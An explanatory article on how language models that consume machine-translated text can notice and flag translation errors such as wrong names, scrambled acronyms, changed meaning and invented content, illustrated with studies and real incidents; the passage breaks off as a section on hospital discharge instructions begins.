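# How language models should detect and flag errors in machine-translated text they are given

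## When a language model works from translated text

Machine translation software converts text or speech from one language into another. For most of its history, people read the output themselves. Increasingly, the output goes to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a person sees only what the model produces from it, such as a summary or an answer to a question. If the translation names the wrong man or turns a denial into an admission, the model starts from a false statement in fluent English.

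The *source text* is what someone writes or says in one language. A translation system turns it into the *upstream translation*, which the *consuming model* reads and then answers, summarises or acts on. A person then relies on the result, or another program carries it out. This chain is a *cascade* if each step receives only the previous step's output. In a cascade, no later step can repair a mistranslation by going back to the original wording.

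### Where such chains exist

Online shops use systems in which a language model works from translated text. *OneQuery* (2026) describes a multilingual shop's search system in which one model identifies the language of a query, another corrects the spelling, another translates it into English and a last one labels the parts of the English version, so the last model does not receive what the customer typed. The farm-advice system in *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) converts spoken Hindi questions to text, sends the text to Google's translation service and does the remaining steps in English. Speech recognition errors and translation errors can both enter before the system starts answering, and translated subtitles for speech carry the same two risks.

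News monitoring uses translation on a much larger scale. The GDELT Project's *An Infinite Stream of Content* describes live translation, for data-analysis programs, of all the news the project monitors in 65 languages. In aid work, translation into English lets relief staff read local reports and social media posts. Case files are less well documented, but Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, cite research on British public services in which staff frequently used machine translation without formal training. Somebody can ask a model to summarise a case file months after a statement in it was translated that way.

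Web pages and archives are harder to measure. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that 9.4% of the distinct English sentences in a large web collection, and 17.5% of the French ones, had a counterpart in another language. These figures suggest how often a model that fetches a page may be reading one side of a translated pair, with no sign of which side. They don't show how much of the web is machine-translated, because they include human translations and count originals as well as their translations.

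Google's products translate around a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). That total excludes translations by Microsoft, DeepL and chat assistants. Language models read only some of all this machine-translated text.

### Why a wrong translation can read well

Google Translate began in 2006 with statistical translation, moved to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses Google's Gemini language models. The statistical systems translated in short phrases. The GDELT Project's blog series *Experiments With Machine Translation* attributes their high fidelity to the source to this phrase-by-phrase approach, and the success of neural systems to their seemingly human fluency.

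A neural system writes its translation one word (or piece of a word) at a time. If x is the source text and y₁, y₂ … yₙ are the words of the translation, the system scores a translation as

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x).

Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the source and the words already written. Every word choice therefore depends on both what the source says and what usually comes next in the target language. When the source contains a name that was rare in the training data, or is in a language with little training text, it influences the choice less, but the usual phrasing of the target language influences it as strongly as ever. The system then writes something that sounds right. A large language model used as a translator works the same way, but it learned the usual phrasing from far more text.

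In the most extreme case, the translation has no connection to the original. The GDELT Project gives an example in flawless English about an office of Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States, which is unrelated to the sentence it was supposed to translate. Milder cases are harder to catch. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala, distinguishes output that is wholly detached from the source, output that keeps the topic but invents facts, and output that is coherent and grammatical but reverses the logic or replaces a word with its opposite. According to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), language models used as translators add material that is even harder to detect because it is perfectly fluent and only partly detached from the source.

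*AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports on a study of 119 Wikipedia articles that the Open Knowledge Association translated with AI help, across ten language pairs. Editors changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Between 5 and 6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original.

People have long relied on clumsy wording to tell when a translation needs checking, and they do poorly without that cue. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people a series of five machine-translated news passages. The fourth was good for one group, clumsy but roughly accurate for another, and smooth but misleading for the rest. After each passage, participants saw a correct human translation, so the third group could see that the smooth version was misleading. Clumsiness still reduced participants' trust far more than inaccuracy did. This was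 a small pilot with one passage of each kind.

Xiao and colleagues ran a larger test with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps by reading her messages alongside English translations and picking the photograph that matched each message. One message read "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas", meaning that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes instead of the decorated floor. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice errors of any kind, including clumsy English that English speakers had noticed when the researchers checked the materials. The researchers attribute this to visitors not knowing how else to proceed, rather than to any particular trust in the translations. The stakes were low,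 and people may check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them.

A language model knows more languages and more facts than most museum visitors, so it may do better at spotting translation errors. But some errors leave no sign in the translated text. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined school-style arithmetic problems that human translators had put into other languages. In one English problem, glasses cost $5 each, but *every second* glass costs 60% of that price. The German version says *each additional* glass. Ten glasses cost $40 under the English wording and $32 under the German. Both versions make sense, so a model can solve the German one correctly and still get the wrong answer to the original problem.

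*Translating the Translator* (2026) traced translation errors through a chain of three AI agents. The first translated into English, the second reasoned in English and the third translated back. Across 1,200 runs, the researchers scored the first agent's English by how closely its strings of characters matched those in a correct English answer. The average score was about 84 in the runs that succeeded and 57 in those that failed. This is a correlation, and the score does not cleanly separate bad translation from bad reasoning afterwards, but the gap is what one would expect if the second agent cannot recover facts that the translation lost.

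### What the model can see

How much a language model can do about a translation error depends on the material it has been given. Suppose, for example, that it has to work out where the woman in the museum sentence was standing.

- The model has only the English, and nothing marks it as a translation. "Write letters and signs of many languages" is an odd thing to find in a list of places someone visited. But people write odd things, and a model could even take the sentence as an instruction and start writing.
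- The model has only the English, but a label or a user has told it that the text is a translation. The words are the same. Mistranslation is now a good explanation for the oddity, and the model can lower its confidence in "write", though it cannot confirm what the Spanish said.
- The model also has the Spanish. It can see that *pisé* means "I stepped on" and correct the sentence. Judging a translation from the source and the translation alone, with no correct version to compare, goes by the name of *quality estimation*.
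- The model can also act: run the Spanish through another translation system, search for a name, or ask the woman whether the letters were on the floor. This takes time, and asking requires somebody who can answer.

Having the source text does not guarantee a good comparison. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people English texts beside supposed translations, which were also in English so that participants didn't need to know a foreign language. One version favoured readability and lost content, while a researcher had restored lost content in the other. With simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius, the difference was only 0.02, although the source was on the screen throughout. The study used only two texts of each kind and tested people,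 not language models, but it gives a reason to test whether a model uses the source it is given rather than assume that it does.

The system's builders usually decide which of these positions the model is in. The farm-advice service has the Hindi question when it calls the translator, but its later steps use only English. GDELT's designers instead let the analysis programs go back to the translation step for clarification.

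### Why not read the original?

A capable multilingual model could avoid upstream translation errors by reading the Hindi itself. This is often the right design for widely spoken languages.

A language model's comprehension of the source language gets weaker as the language gets rarer. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested translation of pandemic-related text in 36 languages in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* They counted output as usable if it passed minimum scores on two measures of overlap with a human translation. Every system did well with the major languages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced usable translations into English, the direction closest to reading, for 13 of the languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities. The dedicated Google and Microsoft services each did so for 12, GPT-5.4 for 10 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for only 6. No system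 reached even a borderline score for Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Several of the language models were small, so the best current models may well do better. Translation scores also measure comprehension only indirectly.

Translating first can help a model that reads a language poorly. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, trained models to call a translator only when their own reading was unreliable. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, average accuracy was 8.4 percentage points higher than with a standard training method, and the gains were particularly large in languages with little training data. But *How and Where to Translate?* (2025) reviews studies that found the benefit varied with the task, the language, the model and the quality of the translation. The languages for which a model most needs a translator are often the ones that translators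 handle worst.

Sometimes the model has only the translation. The system may have discarded the original, a news service may have sent only its English version, or a caseworker may have pasted in a statement that someone else translated last year. Knowing the source language then helps only indirectly, by letting the model guess which foreign word could have produced a strange English one.

### Noticing, judging and saying

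To handle translated text well, a model has to notice that a passage may be wrong, judge whether the error matters, and say so. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* includes an arithmetic problem whose translation has "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday". A model can sometimes infer the intended day from context and answer correctly. That is useful, but if the model doesn't mention the correction, the user never learns that the document has the wrong day and may copy it elsewhere. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested noticing and judging errors together by giving models a source and a translation and asking whether the translation had a serious error. This test can't show whether a model would have flagged the error unasked.

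A model needs to judge how serious each error is because most translation errors are harmless, and reporting every awkward preposition would make the important corrections easy to miss. In the Wikipedia study, roughly one error in eighteen changed the meaning. A *critical error* is one that changes the meaning enough to cause harm or a wrong decision. Wrong names, misread acronyms and lost negations are typical candidates.

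A *flag* is a statement by the model that a given passage may be mistranslated, and why. A model that never flags anything accepts mistranslations and repeats them in its own fluent, confident prose, which makes the errors harder to notice. A model can also fail by flagging constantly. A flag on a correctly translated passage is a *false alarm*, and false alarms can easily outnumber justified flags when real errors are rare. Martindale and Carpuat counted 434 misleading passages among 43,911 from the translation systems in a 2016 competition, just under 1%. At a rate of 1%, a model that catches 90% of misleading passages and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones would raise 90 justified flags and 495 false alarms in 10,000 passages, so more than five in six of its flags would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the good passages, it would raise 99 false alarms, and nearly half of its flags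 would be right.

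## Wrong names, wrong acronyms and changed meaning

To flag only the few serious errors in a translation, a model must be able to recognise them. An *entity substitution* replaces the correct person, place, organisation, product or drug with a different one. An *acronym collision* treats an acronym as standing for something else with the same letters. *Meaning drift* keeps the people and things the same but changes the claims about them, such as who acted, how much, on what condition, or whether it happened at all. Translation systems also invent content, which researchers call hallucination. The cause of an error often determines whether the translated text contains any sign of it, so causes matter even when a model has only the English.

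### How a name turns into something else

In January 2020 China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar, and Facebook's automatic translation from Burmese into English called him "Mr Shithole". The phrase appeared throughout the English version of a statement on the official page of Myanmar's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. Google's translator did not make the mistake. According to the Taipei Times (2020), Facebook's system did not have Xi's name in its Burmese database and guessed. *President Shithole*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collects the explanations. Burmese spells the name roughly as it sounds, which is close to *chi kyin phyin*, a string of ordinary Burmese words for excrement and the backside. Facebook's tests with similar words beginning "xi" and "shi" gave the same result. Julian Wheatley, who worked through the Burmese text for the blog, still found the explanation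 a bit far-fetched.

People noticed this error because the nearest-sounding match was obscene. If it had been another politician's name, the English would have read like ordinary news.

Neural translation systems don't need a database of names, but they also make mistakes with rare ones. They handle text in *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words, chosen mostly by how often they occur in training text. They split a rare name into several fragments that also occur in unrelated words. The same can happen to words other than names. *Impact of Domain-Adapted Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Medical Domain* (Rios, Chereji and colleagues, 2022) tested an English–Romanian system on medical abstracts. "Burst", in a text about brain activity under anaesthesia, became *arsură* ("burn"), and "burst suppression" became "pulmonary suppression". The researchers suspect that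 the way the system splits words caused these errors.

Some names are also ordinary words. *Towards Better Understanding of Cybercrime* (Valeros, Širokova et al., 2024) compares translations of messages from a Russian hacking group. One message joked that today had not gone well for *Segodnya*, a news site whose name means "today". Google Translate produced "Today, 'today' did not set", which no longer identifies the site. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, kept the name but turned another site, *Apostrof*, into "Apostrophe". Google also altered web addresses, changing strana.today to "Strana.tude" and espreso.tv to "Espresso.TV". The second error is harder to notice because the result looks like a real address.

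Names are also hard to move between writing systems because one character can have several readings. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (Bae, Kil and colleagues, 2026) studied the translation into modern Korean of a Korean royal secretariat's diary, written in Chinese characters between 1623 and 1910. The character 金 is read *geum* when it means "metal" and *Kim* when it is a surname, the most common in Korea. Likewise, 沈 is read *chim* when it means "to sink" and *Sim* when it is a surname. A software library that converts characters one at a time therefore changed the name of the official Sim-yeol to Chim-yeol, a name that does not exist. For 157 names missing from the researchers' database of historical people, the library's reading differed from the human translator's 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the 370 names in the database.

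A translation can also use the same name for two people, or two names for one person. *PORTULAN ExtraGLUE Datasets and Models* (2024) gives examples from DeepL, a commercial translation service. "Jane gave Joan candy" became "A Joana deu doces à Joana" in Portuguese, which means that Joana gave sweets to Joana. In another text, John stayed "John" in one sentence and became "João" in the next, so a summariser could easily report two men.

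A speech translation system has to recognise a spoken name before it can translate it. *Who Are We Talking About?* (2022) found that the most common errors with people's names in speech translation were omitting the name and replacing it with another person's. The sentence can still sound natural after either error.

Names are more often preserved in formal documents. *Towards English* (2026) tested a translation model trained on legal text in English and Mizo, a language of north-east India. Of 842 names and similar items that should have stayed unchanged, the model copied 814 (96.7%) exactly, altered 15 and dropped 13. The alterations followed patterns. For example, the model made "District Councils" singular, which can change which body a ruling refers to.

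*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a scheme for people who grade translations, usually treats a misspelled European name as a minor error if readers can still recognise it and a major one if they can't. That works for spelling variants, but the scheme lists names among errors that "don't directly change meaning", which is too mild for a court report that names the wrong defendant. For a model reading the translation, a better test is whether someone searching for the name as written would find the right person.

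### Measuring accuracy on names

General quality scores are poor at detecting wrong names. *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on this problem. It used short English questions that human translators had put into ten languages, each containing a name that changes a lot between languages. For example, the Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden*. Translated word for word back into English, it becomes "The Young Holden", which sounds like a real book.

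The organisers scored names separately from the rest of the translation. For N names, with eᵢ the system's version of name i and Eᵢ the set of versions that native speakers accept, the score is

M-ETA = (1/N) × Σ I(eᵢ ∈ Eᵢ),

where I is 1 if the version is in the set and 0 otherwise. M-ETA is therefore the share of names that came out right. The organisers also used COMET, a neural network that compares a whole translation with a human one.

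The best system that had to identify the names itself got 77.1% of them right and scored 91.8 on COMET. A system built on GPT-4o with a search component scored 91.7 on COMET but got only 45.3% of the names right. Systems with similar COMET scores can therefore differ by more than 30 points on names. Entries that relied on a language model with little help varied widely, from 13.5% for one GPT-4o entry to 46.7% for another team's prompted GPT model, so the lowest figure is not due to the model alone.

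Looking up the name helps a great deal but does not solve the problem. Some teams used the correct entry in Wikidata, a public database that lists names in many languages, and the best reached 89.1%. Even with the right name available, their systems sometimes produced a literal translation because the right name looked so different from the English.

These percentages do not estimate error rates in ordinary text. The organisers deliberately chose difficult names, many of them titles of books, films and artworks, and tested only translation out of English. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

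Bae and colleagues later showed that name scores can be misleading. Archives that cannot afford expert annotation often use the same database to supply names to a translation model and to mark the results. A wrong name in the database then counts as correct if the model copies it, as with Chim-yeol. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored 94% by this method, but 35% on names that experts had marked and the database had not supplied, about the same as it scored without help. Across four models, supplying names improved accuracy only on the names supplied. A glossary can therefore introduce entity substitutions as well as prevent them, and nothing in the output shows a consuming model that a wrong name came from an official list.

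### Acronyms that change their letters or their meaning

An acronym depends on the word order of its original language. English "multiple organ dysfunction syndrome" becomes MODS. Romanian puts the noun first, so a translator must either keep the English letters or use an established Romanian form.

The system that Rios and colleagues tested did neither. It turned MODS into SMO, ARDS (acute respiratory distress syndrome) into SRA, and DCO (damage control orthopaedics, an approach to treating badly injured patients) into COD. The three native Romanian annotators judged that all of these should have kept their English letters. In other cases the system missed an existing Romanian acronym. "Free radicals" is *radicali liberi*, or RL, but the system swapped the English letters FR and wrote RF.

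A reader can catch this kind of error without seeing the English, by checking an acronym against the initials of the full name or by noticing an acronym that the text never introduced. The text spelled out the respiratory syndrome as *sindrom de detresă respiratorie acută*, but the acronym SRA is missing the D. The system also handled acronyms inconsistently. It left DCO unchanged in the sentence that introduced it but wrote COD a little later, and it kept MODS in one sentence but not in another.

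A translation system can also keep an acronym but expand it incorrectly. The abstracts mention CPAP (continuous positive airway pressure), a treatment that keeps a patient's airway open. The system kept "CPAP" but explained it with a Romanian phrase for continuous positive *blood* pressure. Readers who know the treatment will notice the error, but those who rely on the explanation will misunderstand what CPAP is.

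The collision may only happen later, when another model summarises the Romanian text in English and comes across "the COD group". In English medical notes COD often means "cause of death", so the model may expand the translator's scrambled acronym into that fluent but wrong phrase.

This was an older model, and the annotators examined only 75 segments from 12 abstracts. Training it further on medical documents cut its terminology errors from 98 to 64, but errors in the category that included the scrambled acronyms rose from 9 to 13. The newer legal system in *Towards English* kept 203 of 208 acronyms intact. The five it lost included "P.W.1", a label that Indian courts use for the first prosecution witness.

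When a translator copies an acronym unchanged, the model reading the translation has to work out what it means. "OS" means oxidative stress in one medical paper and overall survival in another. As translators get better at copying acronyms, a larger share of the wrong expansions will probably come from the models that read the translations.

Rare technical terms carry a similar risk even when written in full. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts judged three commercial language models' translations of the physician Galen's ancient Greek. Critical errors clustered around names for body parts, diseases and substances that seldom or never occur in surviving Greek literature, even in passages the models otherwise translated adequately.

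### When the names are right and the statement is wrong

In one message that Valeros and colleagues examined, a hacker team called NoName057(16) boasts that it has again knocked down a "cauldron of anti-Russian propaganda". In GPT-3.5's translation, the team is behind the propaganda site and has itself "been taken down". The translation also renders "attacked" as "attached". Three standard automatic scores rated this version above a correct one. All three reward similarity to a human translation's wording, and swapping two roles changes very few words.

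Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, collected many more cases from exam questions that DeepL had translated from English into other European languages:

- A 14-year-old boy is embarrassed because he has grown breasts. The French version later calls him *cette patiente*, a female patient, and the diagnosis changes with the sex.
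- A history question about the years 600 to 1450 C.E. moves to the same years *before* the common era in French.
- A Danish legal question begins with a tract of 200 acres and later gives it as 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area.
- In a Romanian arithmetic problem, a pound of almonds for $10 becomes a kilogram for $10.
- "In conformity without resolve" becomes "in accordance with the decision" in Slovenian.

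Some of these translations contradict themselves. The French medical question starts with a boy, and the Danish one uses two different units for the same land. The almond example has no such contradiction, since $10 is a believable price for either a pound or a kilogram.

Errors like these affect the models that read the text. Thellmann and colleagues ran eight language models on the translated questions and compared the results with those for the English originals. Among questions a model had answered correctly in English, accuracy was about 6 to 11 percentage points lower when the translation contained an error, depending on which automatic checker marked the errors. The analysis controlled for differences between languages, tests and models, and for faults in the English questions.

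**Negation** errors are the changes in meaning that people worry about most, but current systems handle the simple cases well. One study found that models kept negation almost perfectly in most languages. The exception was Chinese into English, where most of the apparent losses were harmless. The automatic check looked for words like "not", and about 90% of the failures that the researchers inspected had used an opposite instead, such as "unclear" for "not clear". The Slovenian example suggests that "without" and other less obvious negatives need closer checking.

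A model reading a translation can miss a negation that the translator kept. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not". The questions were short and artificial, and no translation was involved, but when a summary reverses a denial, the error may still come from the model that wrote the summary rather than from the translation.

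**People and pronouns** are hard to translate because languages differ in what they require a speaker to state. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English has to pick one, sometimes without any context to decide. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tested a related problem with short English texts in which pronouns show how many people are involved. If an architect is pleased with *her* day and the architect then discusses *his* career, there are two architects. Four open models translated the texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and human readers counted the people in the translations. A high translation quality score did not guarantee that the readers got the number right.

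Words that look alike across languages can change an obligation in translation. German *muss nicht* means "does not have to", but a word-for-word reading turns it into "must not". An optional step is then translated as a forbidden one, and the English still reads well.

Sometimes the source has two meanings and the translator picks one. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a growing collection of texts that strong translation models mistranslate, includes a version of an ancient oracle's reply to a soldier: you will go, you will return, never will you die in war. If "never" belongs with "return", the soldier dies. Most models produced a German version that allows only the reading in which he survives. In another example, every model turned an ambiguous Yoruba phrase into a question. These translations give the model reading them no sign that the source was ambiguous.

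**Idioms** translated literally are easier to notice because they usually leave an image that does not belong in the text. The exception is an idiom whose literal meaning also fits, such as "he kicked the bucket" in a story about a farm. In *Be My Cheese?* (2026), native speakers rated seven language models in 15 languages, and figurative language was a persistent weakness even when the grammar was good. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 were more consistent than the others.

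### Small changes over several steps

A text may pass through more than one translation before a model reads it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) simulated the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line, by having language models translate a text repeatedly. Distortion built up along the chain. The amount depended on how similar the intermediate languages were to the original and how common they were in the models' training data. Adding more languages or models often made the distortion worse. Less random word choice and stricter instructions reduced it but did not eliminate it.

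If errors at different steps are independent and no later step repairs them, a detail that each step i preserves with probability pᵢ survives n steps with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. The Mizo system copied 96.7% of names correctly. Two steps with that accuracy would preserve 93.5% of names, and three would preserve 90.4%. A document with 20 names would have about an even chance of keeping every name correct through one step, and about one chance in four through two. Real errors are less independent because the same difficult names tend to fail together, so more documents would have no errors and the others would contain several each.

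Later steps can also work correctly on a wrong input. If a model receives the Romanian almond problem and converts the price back for an American reader, $10 a kilogram becomes $4.54 a pound, less than half the true price. The new figure may look more trustworthy than the original because it is more precise.

### Invented content

*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues), a collection of 350,959 annotated translations in 38 language pairs, describes hallucinations as output that may be fluent but is unfaithful to the source. This definition is broad enough to include a reversed negation. For deciding what to flag, it is more useful to limit the word to content that has no counterpart in the source, like the Jehovah's Witnesses sentence in GDELT's example.

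*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported study by researchers at Alibaba and Tianjin University, seems to show that this happens very often. It tested 17 language models and found hallucination rates between 33% and 58% for most of them, and 84% for one. Slator, a translation trade publication, covered the results in *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board".

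Those percentages come from sentences selected because a model had already failed on them. Four models translated about four million English sentences into 11 widely spoken languages, producing some 16 million translations. Three other models screened the output, and linguists checked what they flagged. This left 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, or about one in 3,000 translations. The 17 models then translated the source sentences behind those hallucinations. In the unselected material, the hallucination rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at roughly 0.24%, or one in 400. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and then rose again with length.

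Wu and colleagues counted untranslated text, text in the wrong language, repeated words and invented additions as hallucinations, but not wrong names or lost negations. Output in the wrong language, which is easy to notice, made up about two-thirds of the failures of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Invented additions, which made up 69% of Qwen3-Max's failures, are much harder to see. In one example, "I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence in which the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. The translation is plausible, but the source doesn't mention a purchase or Tmall.

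The study covered only translation from English into widely spoken languages, so its low overall rate may not hold for languages with little training text. A source in such a language has less influence on the wording of the translation, which makes invented content more likely.

### Which errors leave a trace

Some errors can be much easier to notice than others of the same kind. The judgements in the last column below are inferred from the examples above and are not measured detection rates.

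| Error | Visible trace in the translation | Could a reader without the source catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name translated as an ordinary word | A common word or strange phrase where a name belongs | Usually |
| Name replaced by another plausible name | None, unless it conflicts with known facts | Rarely, and only with outside knowledge |
| Two people merged, or one split | Somebody acts on themselves, or a new person appears without introduction | Often if merged, less often if split |
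| Acronym with its letters reordered | Initials do not match the words beside them, or two versions appear in one text | Often, if the full term is there |
| Acronym intact but wrongly expanded | The expansion does not suit the subject | Sometimes, with subject knowledge |
| Lost negation or swapped roles | A contradiction elsewhere in the text | Only if the rest of the text gives it away |
| Changed number, date or unit | Mixed units, or an impossible total or date | Sometimes; a plausible value leaves no trace |
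| Wrong gender or pronoun | The description changes partway through | Sometimes, if an earlier correct reference survives |
| Changed obligation, or an ambiguity settled silently | Usually none | Rarely |
| Idiom taken literally | An image that does not belong | Usually |
| Repetition or output in the wrong language | Obvious | Yes |
| Invented detail | Usually none | Rarely |

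## Translation errors in emergencies, policing, news and health care

In most documented cases, people rather than language models relied on the faulty translation. A model summarising posts for the police or explaining a hospital leaflet would receive the same text, so these cases suggest which errors it could detect and what flagging them could change.

### A greeting that led to an arrest

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling beside a bulldozer. His Arabic caption meant "good morning". According to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, and police suspected that he was planning to do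 the same. They arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, realised their mistake after questioning him and released him within hours.

The claim that officers relied solely on the translation matters most here, and it comes from Haaretz alone. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, quotes a police spokeswoman who confirmed an arrest "on suspicion of incitement", but attributes this claim to Haaretz. Haaretz wrote that the district police had confirmed the details, but Inquirer's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that the police neither confirmed nor denied them.

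The cause of the error is also unclear. According to Magid, a single letter separates the colloquial Arabic for "good morning to you all" from "hurt them". Haaretz's own explanation involves a Latin-letter spelling that resembles the verb "to hurt" but is not an Arabic word. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* calls this explanation puzzling.

Nothing in the Hebrew looked wrong, and the two-word caption had no surrounding text to contradict it. The coffee and the smile in the photo suited a greeting, but the officers gave more weight to the bulldozer, which made the mistranslation more convincing.

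There was still reason to doubt the translation, because real threats are rare. Suppose one caption in 100,000 is a threat, and the software turns one harmless caption in 20,000 into a threat. Among 100,000 captions there would be one real threat and about five false ones, so about five in six apparent threats would be mistranslations. These rates are invented, but most apparent cases of any event will be false if the event is rarer than the mistranslations that look like it.

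A model screening posts for the police could have pointed out that "attack them" was a machine translation of a very short Arabic caption, and that an Arabic speaker should read the original before anyone acted. The Arabic was on the same page, so the check would have taken about a minute.

Translation software can also add a threat that isn't in the source. 404 Media reported that Instagram's translation feature inserted the word "terrorist" into the profiles of some Palestinian users. The profiles combined the word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". One was translated as "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". Instagram's owner, Meta, apologised and said it had fixed the problem. People rarely call themselves terrorists in their own profiles, so a model given only the translation has reason to suspect an error, but it would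 need the Arabic to confirm that the software added the word.

Police have also kept using a translation app after its output was visibly garbled. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, an interpreter's blog post (rpstranslations, 2026), describes a 2018 traffic stop in Pennsylvania in which a state trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver passed a phone running Google Translate back and forth. One of the driver's translated answers included the words "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper then used the same app to ask for consent to a search, despite having professionally translated Spanish consent forms in the patrol car. A court threw out the evidence, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2021. (In a similar case in Kansas, the Spanish was grammatical and the error was harder to see.) Telling the trooper that the answer could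 not count as consent, and to use the printed form, would have helped more than a warning that the output was garbled, which was already obvious.

### A death notice for the wrong person

On 15 July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute on Instagram to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. The post was in Kannada, the state's main language. Meta's automatic English translation suggested that Siddaramaiah himself had died, Orie reports in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death*. VnExpress' *Meta apologizes for AI translation error* quotes the translation, which began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." A second sentence described someone viewing Saroja Devi's body and paying "his last respects".

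This is meaning drift, because the translation names both people correctly but attributes the death to the wrong one. The full stop in the actress's initial, "B.", may have contributed to the error. The translation splits her name between two sentences at that point, as if the software had read the full stop as the end of the first sentence.

A careful reader could catch this error without knowing Kannada. The first sentence is ungrammatical, and the post came from the account of the man reported dead. The reader could then correct the error from the second sentence, in which the man pays his respects to Sarojadevi's body, so she is the one who died and he is alive.

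A program that collects news might still pick out the first five words and report the death of a head of government. A summary that flagged the error could instead say that the post probably mourned the actress, and that the apparent announcement of Siddaramaiah's death contradicted the rest of the text. A quick search for other reports of his death would have settled whether he had died.

Siddaramaiah's media adviser complained to Meta the next day. The chief minister warned the public that translations on such platforms are often inaccurate, and called the errors especially dangerous in official communication, according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025). Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. But when CNN (2025) checked the translation again that Friday, it said the actress, "who passed away yesterday", was paying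 "his last respects". The new version read more smoothly and no longer said the chief minister had died, but it was still wrong, and a reader in a hurry would be less likely to notice the error.

### A disputed name in NHK's subtitles

Japan controls the Senkaku Islands, which China claims and calls the Diaoyu Islands. On 10 February 2025 Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, streamed an English-language report on China's reaction to a meeting between the leaders of Japan and the United States. The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025) quotes two of the Chinese subtitles, "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands". An NHK employee noticed the wording, and the broadcaster ended its whole multilingual subtitle service that day. Two days later NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, called the translations unstable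 and said that NHK urgently needed its own AI translation system.

According to Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), NHK's service made English subtitles from the broadcast's audio, and Google's AI then translated the subtitles into other languages in real time.

This error is hard for any detector to catch because the translation refers to the right place by its usual Chinese name, Diaoyu. A score such as M-ETA, which accepts any version of a name that native speakers consider correct, would probably mark it as right. But the translation made a Japanese public broadcaster appear to be using China's name for territory that Japan controls.

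A model given only the Chinese text could notice that "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" combines China's name with Japan's view of where the islands belong. "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands" offers no such clue, because a Chinese-language newspaper could print that sentence in an ordinary report. If a model flagged every disputed place name, most of its flags would be false alarms. To flag only the errors, it would have to know who was speaking and which name that speaker normally uses.

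How much the error matters also depends on the user's purpose. It does not affect a user who wants to know what the report was about. But if an analyst asks how different broadcasters refer to the islands, a model relying on the subtitles alone could conclude that NHK had adopted China's name. The model should explain that the name came from translation software, so it is not evidence of NHK's position. The English subtitles would confirm this.

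### Hospital discharge instructions

Patients leaving hospital receive written instructions about medicines, warning signs and follow-up visits. A family might receive a machine translation of these instructions and ask a chatbot to explain it. The chatbot is then the consuming model, and the English original may be in a hospital record that it cannot access.

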